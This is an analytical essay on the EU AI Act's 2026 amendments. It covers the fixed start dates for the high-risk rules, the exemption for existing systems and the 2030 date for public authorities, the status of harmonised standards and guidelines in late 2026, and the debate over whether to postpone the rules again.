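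If the regulation had entered into force on 1 September instead, the Annex III rules would have applied in their original form from 2 August. If the recruitment firm had launched a new CV-sorting tool on 10 August, it would have needed a risk management system, technical documentation and a completed self-assessment, with no harmonised standard to follow. A company launching an emotion recognition system would have needed a notified body, and might not have found one. Employers using newly launched recruitment tools would also have had duties, and a rejected applicant could have relied on the right to an explanation.

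The gap would have affected mainly companies launching or redesigning Annex III systems in August 2026, and their simplest precaution would have been to wait a few weeks. Systems sold before 2 August would have stayed outside the rules until their design changed significantly, and Annex I systems had until August 2027 in any case.

On 1 September the new regulation would have postponed the rules to December 2027, but this would not automatically have made the August sales lawful. A national authority could still have pursued them in theory, but several member states had been late in setting up their authorities, and few authorities would have wanted to open a case under rules the legislature had just postponed. A company facing a fine could also have cited the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which a lighter penalty applies if the law introduces one after a criminal offence. EU courts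 have applied the same principle to some administrative penalties.

A sale in breach of the rules on 10 August might also not have counted towards the lasting exemption for existing systems. Under recital 21 of the regulation's agreed text, that exemption depends on at least one unit having reached the market "lawfully" before the rules start. The firm could probably have solved this by selling another copy after 1 September, when no high-risk rules applied. But the recital also treats the first sale of a model as decisive, so an authority might have disagreed.

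Parliament and Council could have prevented such a gap by making the postponement retroactive to 2 August, which EU law allows in exceptional cases if it respects people's legitimate expectations. They could also have separated the dates from the rest of the file and passed them first in a short law, as the EU did for its sustainability reporting rules in April 2025, less than two months after the Commission's proposal. Because the two mandates contained the same dates, such a law could have passed in spring 2026, and companies would have known the new timetable months earlier. But passing the dates first would also have removed the deadline that pushed both sides to compromise on everything else.

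## What the adopted regulation says, and what is left of the link

Since 27 July 2026 the AI Act has had fixed start dates for its high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The late standards are still the legislature's main reason for the delay, but their arrival no longer affects when the rules start.

### The new Article 113

The European Union's 2026 regulation replaces point (c) of Article 113, which had given Annex I systems until 2 August 2027. The new point (c) sets one date for each annex. It covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, except the Commission's duty under Article 6(5) to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It does not require a confirming decision or a waiting period, and it does not mention standards.

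Both dates in the adopted law are the proposal's backstop dates, when the rules would have started if the Commission had never adopted a confirming decision. The law removes the possibility of an earlier start, which companies would have had to plan for and which could have benefited the people the systems affect.

Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026), a law firm's note on the political deal, accurately describes the change as fixed dates in place of a "conditional trigger mechanism". White & Case's note, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, warns that the later dates apply only to Chapter III, so other duties can cover the same system sooner. For example, a company that launches a chatbot in autumn 2026 to interview job applicants must design it so that applicants know they are dealing with a machine, even though the high-risk rules for that chatbot are more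 than a year away.

### A recital in place of a condition

Recital 40 of the adopted regulation keeps the proposal's reasons for the delay almost word for word. But it replaces the description of a "mechanism that links the entry into application to the availability of measures", found in the proposal as the Council of the EU circulated it, with a statement that the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place "in due time". The start date is now set first and the Commission is supposed to have the support ready by then, whereas under the proposal the date would have depended on when the support was ready.

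That statement is not a condition, because recitals are not binding. The European Court of Justice applied this principle in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005). A German company had received a refund for exporting cheese to Yugoslavia in 1990, but the customs office later demanded the money back because the cheese was for processing. According to a recital in the refund regulation, the refund level for cheese assumed direct consumption, so the German court asked whether cheese for processing qualified. The Court answered that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can use it to depart from the act's provisions or to read them in a way clearly contrary to their wording.

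Article 113 leaves very little to interpret. If the standard on bias is still missing on 2 December 2027, the firm that sells the CV-sorting tool will still have to meet the data quality requirements, without a presumption of conformity. A commercial provider of an emotion recognition system will need a notified body. Neither could argue that the Commission's failure to do what recital 40 calls for means the rules have not started.

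Recital 1 of the 2026 regulation still describes the AI Act as a law whose rules all apply by 2 August 2027. That was true of the 2024 text, but under the new Article 113 the rules for Annex I systems start a year later, so it would be unwise to take start dates from recitals.

Recital 40 could still help a company a little. When an authority sets a fine under the AI Act, it must consider all relevant circumstances, and the company could cite the recital as evidence that the legislature expected the Commission to provide help. A court might accept that as a reason for a lower fine, but it would not make the system lawful.

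The Commission cannot move the dates by itself. Article 113 of the Act sets them, and it is not among the provisions that Article 97 lets the Commission supplement or amend through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that Parliament or the Council can veto. The Commission can remove a use such as recruitment software from Annex III under Article 7, but only if that use no longer poses a significant risk, so the lack of a standard is not grounds for removal.

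A second postponement would therefore need another amending law. The 2026 regulation took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, even though all three institutions were in a hurry. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a new delay for Annex III systems by late March 2027. A law that changed only the dates could pass faster, as the one on sustainability reporting did in 2025.

### Support measures with and without a deadline

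The regulation does contain some binding duties to provide support, and a few have deadlines:

| Support measure | Deadline | Time before the Annex III rules | Time before the Annex I rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law (Article 96(1)(g)) | 1 August 2027 | Not relevant | 12 months |
| Delegated acts limiting AI requirements that a product law already covers (Article 2(13)) | 2 August 2027 | Not relevant | 12 months |
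| Guidance and a template for the post-market monitoring plan (Article 72(3)) | 2 September 2027 | 3 months | 11 months |
| Guidelines on the requirements and on the duties in Articles 25 and 26 (Article 96(1)(a)) | None | – | – |
| Request for standards that cover the AI Act and product law together (Article 40(2)) | "Without undue delay" | – | – |

For comparison, the proposal's waiting periods were 6 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems.

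The guidelines due on 1 August 2027 are for makers of Annex I products, such as the surgical robot. Three provisions of the AI Act let these companies build the AI requirements into the testing, risk management and quality management that their product law already requires. The guidelines are to explain how, so that a company can keep one risk file instead of two. They should arrive a year before the rules start, which matches the waiting period in the proposal.

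The delegated acts could exempt the same companies from some requirements where medical device law or another product law in Section A of Annex I protects people at least as well. After the Commission adopts an act, Parliament and Council have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. If the Commission adopts an act on the last permitted day, the robot's maker might not know until February 2028 which requirements it can ignore, and would have six months left to comply.

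Annex III providers have less time with the guidance on post-market monitoring. The monitoring plan describes how a provider will collect and analyse information about its system after sale. It is part of the technical documentation, so the recruitment firm must have it ready before it sells a system under the new rules. Under the 2024 Act, the Commission was to produce a binding template by 2 February 2026, six months before the original start date. The 2026 regulation replaces this with guidance and a voluntary template, which providers get only three months before the new start date. That is probably enough time to write a plan, but it may not be enough to set up the monitoring, for instance if the firm has to persuade hundreds of employers to report whom they hired.

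A comparison with the proposal's six months makes the proposal look slightly better than it was, though. The Commission had proposed the same guidance without any deadline, and under that proposal it could have adopted the confirming decision before the guidance existed. Even a late deadline is therefore an improvement.

The regulation sets no deadline for the most important documents, the harmonised standards and the guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. The guidelines would explain what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means in practice, and the Commission could publish them in November 2027 without breaking the regulation. Parliament and Council mostly set deadlines for help with paperwork and with overlapping laws.

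A missed deadline would not delay the rules either, but it would expose the Commission to a lawsuit. Under Article 72(3), the Commission "shall adopt" the monitoring guidance by a set date. The General Court ruled against the Commission over a duty worded the same way in a case about hormone-disrupting chemicals, and a member state could bring a similar case here. Recital 40 uses "should", so it does not support such a case.

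The new request for joint standards will probably come too late for the first products. Under recital 21, the joint standards should build on harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal, both for the AI Act and for the product laws. The drafters therefore cannot finish until JTC 21 has. The first AI Act standards needed about three and a half years from request to expected delivery. If a request in early 2027 took as long, the results would arrive in mid-2030, two years after the Annex I rules start. Drafters who begin with finished texts should be quicker, but they would have to be more than twice as fast to be on time. The regulation also allows "standardisation deliverables" other than harmonised standards, and these might not give a presumption of conformity.

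The regulation handles the shortage of assessors separately. Notified bodies that already work under a Section A product law may assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, if the authorities have checked certain of their qualifications. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. According to recital 18, their interim power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the Annex I rules start. The article sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power. If the two conflict, the article prevails, and an assessor that has applied in time can probably keep working. The 18 months were already in the proposal, and it seems nobody adjusted them to the later start date.

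Machinery is handled separately because Parliament and Council moved it to Section B of Annex I. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Late AI standards would still affect machine builders, because until machinery law has its own AI standards, builders can get a presumption of conformity by following those written for the AI Act.

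### Systems already on the market

The start date also determines which systems have to comply. Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's *Recital 177* page gives the original reasons for the exemption: legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for users.

The 2024 wording of *Article 111* set the cut-off at 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system. The 2026 regulation ties it to "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". Chapter III has several dates of application, because its sections on notified bodies and conformity assessment started to apply in 2025 and 2026. The only sensible reading is that the phrase means the date on which Sections 1 to 3 start to apply to the kind of system concerned, so the cut-off is now 2 December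 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

For Annex III systems, the cut-off for the exemption moved by 16 months, the same as the start date. For Annex I systems, it moved by 24 months while the start date moved by only 12, because the 2024 Act had given them a later start date than Annex III systems but the same cut-off. Under the 2024 Act, a surgical robot model first sold in March 2027 would not have qualified for the exemption, and units sold from August 2027 would have had to comply. Now the maker can sell the same model indefinitely without meeting the AI requirements. Summaries of the regulation usually compare only the start dates, so the extra year is easy to miss.

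The new cut-off also confused some people who followed the file closely. The Commission had proposed a movable cut-off in November 2025, and the adopted text keeps it with only a small change of wording. But the law firm Slaughter and May's note *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* reported that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still used 2 August 2026, and wrongly attributed this to the omnibus negotiations not having covered the exemption.

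Critics warned of this before the law passed. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, as saying that hiring software marketed before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless it changes substantially. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" and warned that it encourages companies to launch the riskiest systems early, because those systems carry the most obligations.

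The exemption dates from 2024, and the delay enlarged this existing loophole. The exemption is more attractive the longer a company can go without a significant redesign. That may be many years for a medical device, which is expensive to recertify. Recruitment software changes much faster, so a firm that kept an old model only to stay exempt would soon be selling a worse product than its competitors.

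Much will therefore depend on what counts as a significant change, which the law leaves vague. Recital 177 treats the term as essentially the same as "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment. An exempt system has never had such an assessment, so there is no plan to compare it with. If the recruitment firm retrains its model every quarter on new applications, it will have to decide for itself when the result is a different design. Recital 39 of the 2026 regulation adds to the difficulty because it first requires that the design remain "unchanged" and then refers only to a "significant change". Article 111(2) uses the second test, so small updates should not end the exemption.

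The rule that one lawful sale protects every later unit of the same type and model also comes from recital 39, and it is a generous reading of Article 111(2). In EU product law, "placing on the market" normally refers to each individual item, so a unit sold in 2029 would have to meet the rules of 2029. The article itself does not mention types or models. A court could still accept the recital's reading, because the article refers to "systems", which can cover a whole product line. But companies that plan to rely on the exemption for years face a risk, because its most valuable part, like the promise of timely support, appears only in a recital.

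The exemption applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers as well as providers, so an employer who buys the old version of a CV-sorting tool in 2029 does not have a deployer's duties. A rejected applicant would have to rely on data protection and equality law. The exemption does not affect the bans in Article 5, which apply to both old and new systems.

### The 2030 date for public authorities

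The last sentence of Article 111(2) requires providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 "in any case", even if the design never changes.

The 2024 Act already contained this date, and the 2026 regulation repeats it, but several commentators have misread it. A table in law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, gives 2 August 2026 as the old deadline for such systems and 2 August 2030 as the new one. Mayer Brown (2026) found it unclear whether the omnibus would delay the dates for public authorities. The 2030 date limits the exemption for systems that were on the market before the cut-off and is not a general extension for the public sector. A ministry that buys a newly launched recruitment tool in 2028 gets no extra time. Soares gives the date as 31 December 2030, which is the deadline for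 components of certain large EU databases, such as those for border control.

Because the 2030 date did not change, public bodies have less time between the start of the rules and the end of the exemption. For Annex III systems, that period falls from four years under the 2024 Act to two years and eight months. For Annex I systems, it falls from three years to two. A provider that sells one tool to both companies and ministries will have to make at least the ministries' version comply by August 2030, and may find it cheaper to upgrade the tool for all its customers.

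### A recruitment tool first sold in March 2027

Suppose the recruitment firm sells the first copy of a new CV-sorting tool to a private employer on 15 March 2027. It releases a version with a significantly different design on 1 September 2027 and another on 15 January 2028.

Under the 2024 Act, the rules would have been in force for seven months before the first sale. The firm would have needed risk management, technical documentation and a completed self-assessment before selling anything, and none of the three versions would have been exempt.

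Under the proposal, the answer would have depended on the date of the confirming decision. The first version would have had to comply only if the rules had started by 15 March 2027, which would have required a decision by 15 September 2026. None of the standards would have been ready by then, so the Commission would have had to base its decision on guidelines. If it had made the decision on 1 December 2026, the rules would have started on 1 June 2027, and only the September version would have had to comply.

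Under the adopted law, the firm can sell both the first version and the September version before the rules start on 2 December 2027. Only the January 2028 version has to comply.

| | 2024 Act | Proposal, decision on 1 December 2026 | Proposal, no decision | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules start | 2 August 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Version of March 2027 | Must comply | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
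| Version of September 2027 | Must comply | Must comply | Exempt | Exempt |
| Version of January 2028 | Must comply | Must comply | Must comply | Must comply |

The last two columns are identical because the adopted law has the same effect as the proposal would have had without a decision. For this firm, the choice between the conditional and the fixed date matters only for the September version. For job applicants it could matter longer, because the firm may keep selling that version after 2027 unless it significantly changes the design.

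Because the date is fixed, the firm already knows that a redesign it finishes in November 2027 will fall outside the rules and one it finishes a month later will not, so it has a good reason to bring major changes forward. A competitor that launches an equivalent tool on 2 December 2027 will have to meet every requirement from its first sale.

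## How far standards and guidance have come by December 2026

By early December 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for the high-risk rules in the Official Journal, covering one of the ten subjects it had asked CEN and CENELEC to work on. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft. Providers of Annex III systems had just under a year left before the rules start.

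### Quality management, the first finished standard

The public enquiry on the quality management draft closed on 22 January 2026. The catalogue of iTeh Standards, a seller of standards documents, shows that a formal vote closed on 11 June, almost six months ahead of its due date. The October 2025 shortcut allows a draft to skip that vote after a positive enquiry, so the first standard apparently did not use it. Presumably the experts wanted to change the text after reading the comments.

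CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October, 94 days after adoption. The European Parliament's research service dates the standard to October 2026, which matches the citation rather than the publication in July.

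EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, so it covers how a provider organises its work, including life cycle control and documentation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) somewhat overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything". The firm that sells the CV-sorting tool can now set up a quality management system under it and expect a presumption of conformity for that system once the duty starts in December 2027. The firm still has no standard for testing whether the tool is accurate or biased. The provider of an emotion recognition system gains even less, because it still needs a notified body.

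### The standards still in draft

In November 2025 CEN-CENELEC expected the risk management draft to enter public enquiry "soon". The draft was due to enter enquiry on 12 February 2025 and did so on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. The logging draft had the same due date and entered enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

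The table gives the latest known status for each subject. The Parliament's research service confirmed on 21 October 2026 that every standard except EN 18286 was still under development.

| Subject and number | Article served | Stage | Publication | Cited in the Official Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management, EN 18286 | 17 | Finished | July 2026 | Yes, 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management, prEN 18228 | 9 | Public enquiry from 7 May 2026 | Forecast for 30 March 2027 | No |
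| Data quality, prEN 18284 | 10 | In development | Late 2026 (target set in October 2025) | No |
| Bias, prEN 18283 | 10 | In development | Late 2026 (target set in October 2025) | No |
| Logging, prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Public enquiry from 28 May 2026 | Forecast for 30 May 2027 | No |
| Transparency, prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development | Late 2026 (target set in October 2025) | No |
| Human oversight, prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development | Late 2026 (target set in October 2025) | No |
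| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development | Late 2026 (target set in October 2025) | No |
| Cybersecurity, prEN 18282 | 15 | In development | Late 2026 (target set in October 2025) | No |
| Conformity assessment, prEN 18285 | 43 | In development | Late 2026 (target set in October 2025) | No |

The late 2026 target is probably out of date. CEN and CENELEC set it for all the standards when they adopted the shortcuts, but the two drafts with their own forecasts are now expected later.

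The numbers come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg's standards body issued in July. Its list of major projects includes no general draft on accuracy and robustness. The closest is prEN 18281, which covers evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems and would be of little use to a firm whose software reads job applications.

In November 2025 the committee planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document. It has since split them into three. The split apparently happened in spring 2026, since the risk management draft still refers to prEN 18229-1 by its old combined title. The logging document went to enquiry first. Logging is the most technical of the three subjects and perhaps the easiest for a committee to agree on.

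The drafts depend on one another. A provider applying the logging draft also needs the standards on quality management and risk management, plus ISO/IEC 24970, an international logging standard that was unfinished in July 2026. The risk management draft refers to the logging draft, so a delay to either makes the other harder to use.

### What the two public drafts would require

The 71-page risk management draft describes a cycle. The provider starts from the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm each could cause. It compares these estimates with criteria for acceptable risk and reduces the risks that exceed the criteria. It then judges the remaining risks, individually and overall, and keeps collecting information after the sale.

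The provider has to write those criteria itself. The draft requires them to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The recruitment firm would have to decide how large a gap between women's and men's rejection rates it could accept, and keep evidence for its choice. The draft's annex on setting such criteria for fundamental rights is informative, meaning it contains advice but no requirements. Pouget and colleagues expected in 2023 that the standard would prescribe a process without setting numerical limits.

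The draft fixes the problem that ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 by covering risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and expressly excluding risks to the organisation.

The logging draft is more concrete in places. It requires the provider to determine how much the system must record based on each hazardous situation the provider has identified. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. A job applicant may not suspect discrimination until months after a rejection, so if a provider judges that harm irreversible, it could have to keep the logs for a long time. A separate clause covers systems that identify people remotely and includes recording who reviews the results.

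### Guidelines and common specifications

The AI Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and released a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. The draft has three parts: one on general principles and one on each of the two routes into the high-risk class, with examples (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

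The consultation was due to close on 23 June, but the Commission extended it to 23 July and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the same schedule in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The Commission does not seem to have published a final text by early December.

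William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) remarked that the guidance that industry had requested arrived in the same week that the deadlines moved, although Parliament did not vote on the postponement until four weeks later. datalawgy (2026), in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, suggested that the postponement might offset the delay to the guidelines. It will for Annex III providers if the Commission adopts the final text on 31 December 2026, because they will then have eleven months between the guidelines and the rules, compared with six under the 2024 Act.

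The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so Secure Privacy advises any company that classifies its system differently to keep a written record of its reasons. The guidelines will help providers near the boundary, such as one whose program only converts CVs into a common format, more than firms whose tools score applicants, since those are clearly covered.

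That firm needs the guidelines on the requirements and those on the duties of providers and deployers. The May draft mentions both only as documents that will follow "in the future", and the Commission appears to have published neither since.

There is no sign of common specifications for the high-risk requirements either. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changing the EU's general rules on standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, set clearer deadlines for requested standards, and let companies use interim results of the drafting to support conformity. Using interim results could help AI providers a good deal, since they have drafts but few finished standards. But Parliament and Council would have to adopt the proposal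 well before December 2027 for it to help with Annex III systems.

In the same proposal, the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Four years from the May 2023 request is May 2027, the month for which CEN forecasts the logging standard. JTC 21's AI standards that arrive next spring will therefore meet the new target and be well ahead of the present average. The April 2025 deadline was out of line with both figures because it allowed less than two years.

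### Authorities and assessors

National preparations were still behind when the law changed. Recital 2 of the 2026 regulation lists the "delayed establishment of the governance and the conformity assessment frameworks at national level" as one reason the compliance burden was heavier than expected. It is not clear how many of the 27 member states have since designated all their authorities and assessment bodies.

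Each country needs its own market surveillance authority, because without one nobody there can enforce the rules against the recruitment firm or its customers. But notified bodies work across borders, so a commercial provider of an emotion recognition system may choose any body designated for the task. A Portuguese company could use a German one, for example. The total capacity of notified bodies therefore matters more than the number of countries that have designated one, and a few large bodies could serve much of the market if they had the staff.

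The EU-level institutions are only now taking shape. The advisory forum of stakeholders, which the Commission must consult on any common specifications, elected its two chairs and adopted its rules of procedure at its second meeting on 16 November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The abandoned condition applied to this record

The abandoned condition would have required the Commission to confirm that "adequate measures" were available. The table shows the start dates under four readings of "adequate", from loosest to strictest.

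| What counts as adequate | Possible date of the decision | Annex III rules start | Annex I rules start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 and the draft classification guidelines | 14 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| EN 18286 and the final classification guidelines | 31 December 2026, if the Commission keeps its schedule | 30 June 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| Guidelines on the requirements and duties as well | Unknown; 1 April 2027 as an example | 1 October 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
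| Cited standards on all ten subjects | About 1 September 2027 at the earliest | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

On the strict reading, the Commission could not have adopted a decision by December 2026, because it had cited standards on only one of the ten subjects. CEN does not expect the logging standard until 30 May 2027. If the Commission then took 94 days to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, the decision would come on about 1 September. That is after both cut-offs (2 June for Annex III and 2 August for Annex I), so the rules would have started on the backstop dates.

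Even if the Commission had, implausibly, cited the logging standard and adopted its decision on the day the standard was published, the Annex III rules would have started on 30 November 2027, only two days before the backstop. This assumes that all the other standards were already in place.

It is harder to judge whether the condition was met under the loose reading. Recital 22 of the proposal listed guidelines among the possible measures and set no minimum. Guidelines on classification support compliance with Article 6, which is part of Chapter III. If the Commission had been determined to, it could have declared in October that these guidelines and EN 18286 were adequate together. A decision on 5 December 2026 would have started the rules on 5 June 2027 for Annex III systems and on 5 December 2027 for Annex I systems.

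Such a decision would probably not have survived a court challenge. The guidelines were a consultation draft that the Commission had promised to revise. More importantly, the package could not count as "adequate" because nothing in it explained how to meet Articles 9 to 15. From spring 2027, the recruitment firm would have had to test its data for bias guided only by a standard on office procedures and a draft on whether the law applied to it.

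The third reading is the most reasonable version of the loose one, but its condition is not yet met either, because the guidelines on requirements and duties do not seem to have been published. If the Commission had published them in the first months of 2027, it could have started the Annex III rules two or three months before the backstop.

Under the conditional start, the Commission would most likely not have made a decision by December 2026. This assumes that everyone would still have worked at the same pace, which is uncertain. The Commission might have hurried its guidelines if an early start had depended on them, while companies with people on the standards committee might have been in less of a hurry.

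### Whether firms will have time to use the standards

For quality management, Annex III providers have more than thirteen months between the standard's citation and the start of the rules, a little more than the year Pouget and colleagues thought ideal. For risk management, adding another 94 days to CEN's forecast puts citation in early July 2027, five months before the rules start. For logging, citation would come three months before they start.

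These estimates may be optimistic. The catalogue entry for DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft, shows that public comment in Germany ran until 11 November 2026. The quality management standard took 171 days from the end of its enquiry to adoption. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be ready around 1 May 2027, and the Commission would cite it in early August. The experts could go faster by skipping the formal vote, but would then leave the comments for the next version.

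Annex I providers are much better off. On CEN's forecasts, the maker of the surgical robot would have the cited standard on risk management about thirteen months before its rules start, and the one on logging eleven months before. That is close to the lead time the standards' users originally wanted.

A firm can work from the drafts before the standards are cited. Both are already on sale, with the German edition of the risk management draft starting at about €173. The general method is unlikely to change much, although each draft carries a warning that it may change without notice. The shortcut that weakened the public enquiry also makes the drafts a better guide to the final text, because a draft that skips the formal vote is published without technical changes. But EN 18286 went to a vote anyway, so a firm cannot count on the vote being skipped.

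The main gap is in subjects with no public forecast beyond the old target, especially bias, human oversight and accuracy. These subjects matter most to a rejected applicant, and a firm may need new training data to meet the standards on them. A bias standard that the Commission cites in October 2027 would be nearly useless to a firm that has to finish its tool by December.

### AI agents

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before companies widely sold AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. Agents are hard to fit into a law based on a system's intended purpose. The draft risk management standard uses the Act's definition of intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a company sells an agent for general office work and an employer has it rank job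 applicants, the company may never have intended a high-risk use. The draft notes that a deployer can count as a provider "in certain circumstances", so the employer might have a provider's duties but know little about how the agent works.

The classification guidelines should help with this first problem. The May draft covers "complex or agentic systems", according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). But the guidelines only address whether an agent is high-risk. How to test one is left to the standards, and none of the major projects on Luxembourg's list mentions agents in its title.

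The logging draft defines an event as a change of states "of any type", which easily includes an agent sending an e-mail or editing a file. Its first examples are changes in temperature readings, sensor inputs and processor load, which suit a machine in a factory. The logs are meant to let an authority check afterwards whether the system stayed within its intended purpose. For an agent that takes two hundred small steps across six programs, a provider would have to work out mostly for itself which steps to record and in how much detail.

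A good argument for a process standard is that it stays useful for longer than a numerical limit. If the committee had written fixed test methods in 2024, they would probably be obsolete now. Under a process standard, an agent's provider can identify hazards, set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and monitor the results, just as the recruitment firm can. The definition of foreseeable misuse also already covers interaction with other AI systems.

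Still, a process works only as well as the methods a provider uses in it, and the methods for agents are immature. Agents also tend to run on general-purpose AI models, for which the Commission had not requested any standards by October 2026. It instead points providers of these models to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The standards will probably specify which questions an agent's provider should answer, but leave the provider to work out most of the answers.

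### Whether the rules should wait again

Uuk reports that in November 2026 civil society groups critical of the delay urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act. Events since July give their case some support. The adopted law gave firms more time so that standards could be ready, but a provider can already follow EN 18286 and has no duty to do so for another year. A recruitment tool that reaches the market before December 2027 can also stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly or, if it is intended for public authorities, until August 2030 at the latest.

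Their case is weaker on the original date. On 2 August 2026 the Commission had not cited any standards, and the classification guidelines were still a draft whose consultation had closed ten days earlier. If the rules had started then, large firms would have managed with the help of lawyers, while small firms would have had to guess how to comply.

Companies have been more willing to welcome the extra time. In June, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were relieved, although from August they would still have to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, so banks are among those with the most to prepare.

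Critics of the rules themselves thought the postponement left the main problem unsolved. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that Brussels only gave itself more time. The draft standards partly support this view. A small firm will have to work through a set of standards that refer to one another, and after following the one on risk management it will still have to decide for itself what risk is acceptable. The delay in the standards explains why the rules were hard to follow in 2026, but the rules will still be demanding once the standards are finished. Whether they are excessive depends on what protection one thinks a rejected applicant or a patient is owed.

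How the standards are written is also in dispute. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work on AI more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request comes late for the work on quality management, but it could still matter for the work on bias and human oversight, where outsiders have the most reason to ask who is writing the text.

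No formal proposal for a second postponement seems to exist, and the arguments above do not obviously lead to one. Raposo's complaint is about the substance of the rules, which a later date would not change. But if the drafts on bias and accuracy slip into the second half of 2027, companies could cite missing standards again, as they did in 2025. If a new delay for Annex III systems took as long to pass as the 2026 regulation, the Commission would have to propose it by late March 2027. CEN forecasts the second standard, on risk management, for 30 March, so the Commission would have to decide whether to ask for more time before it knew whether that standard had arrived.
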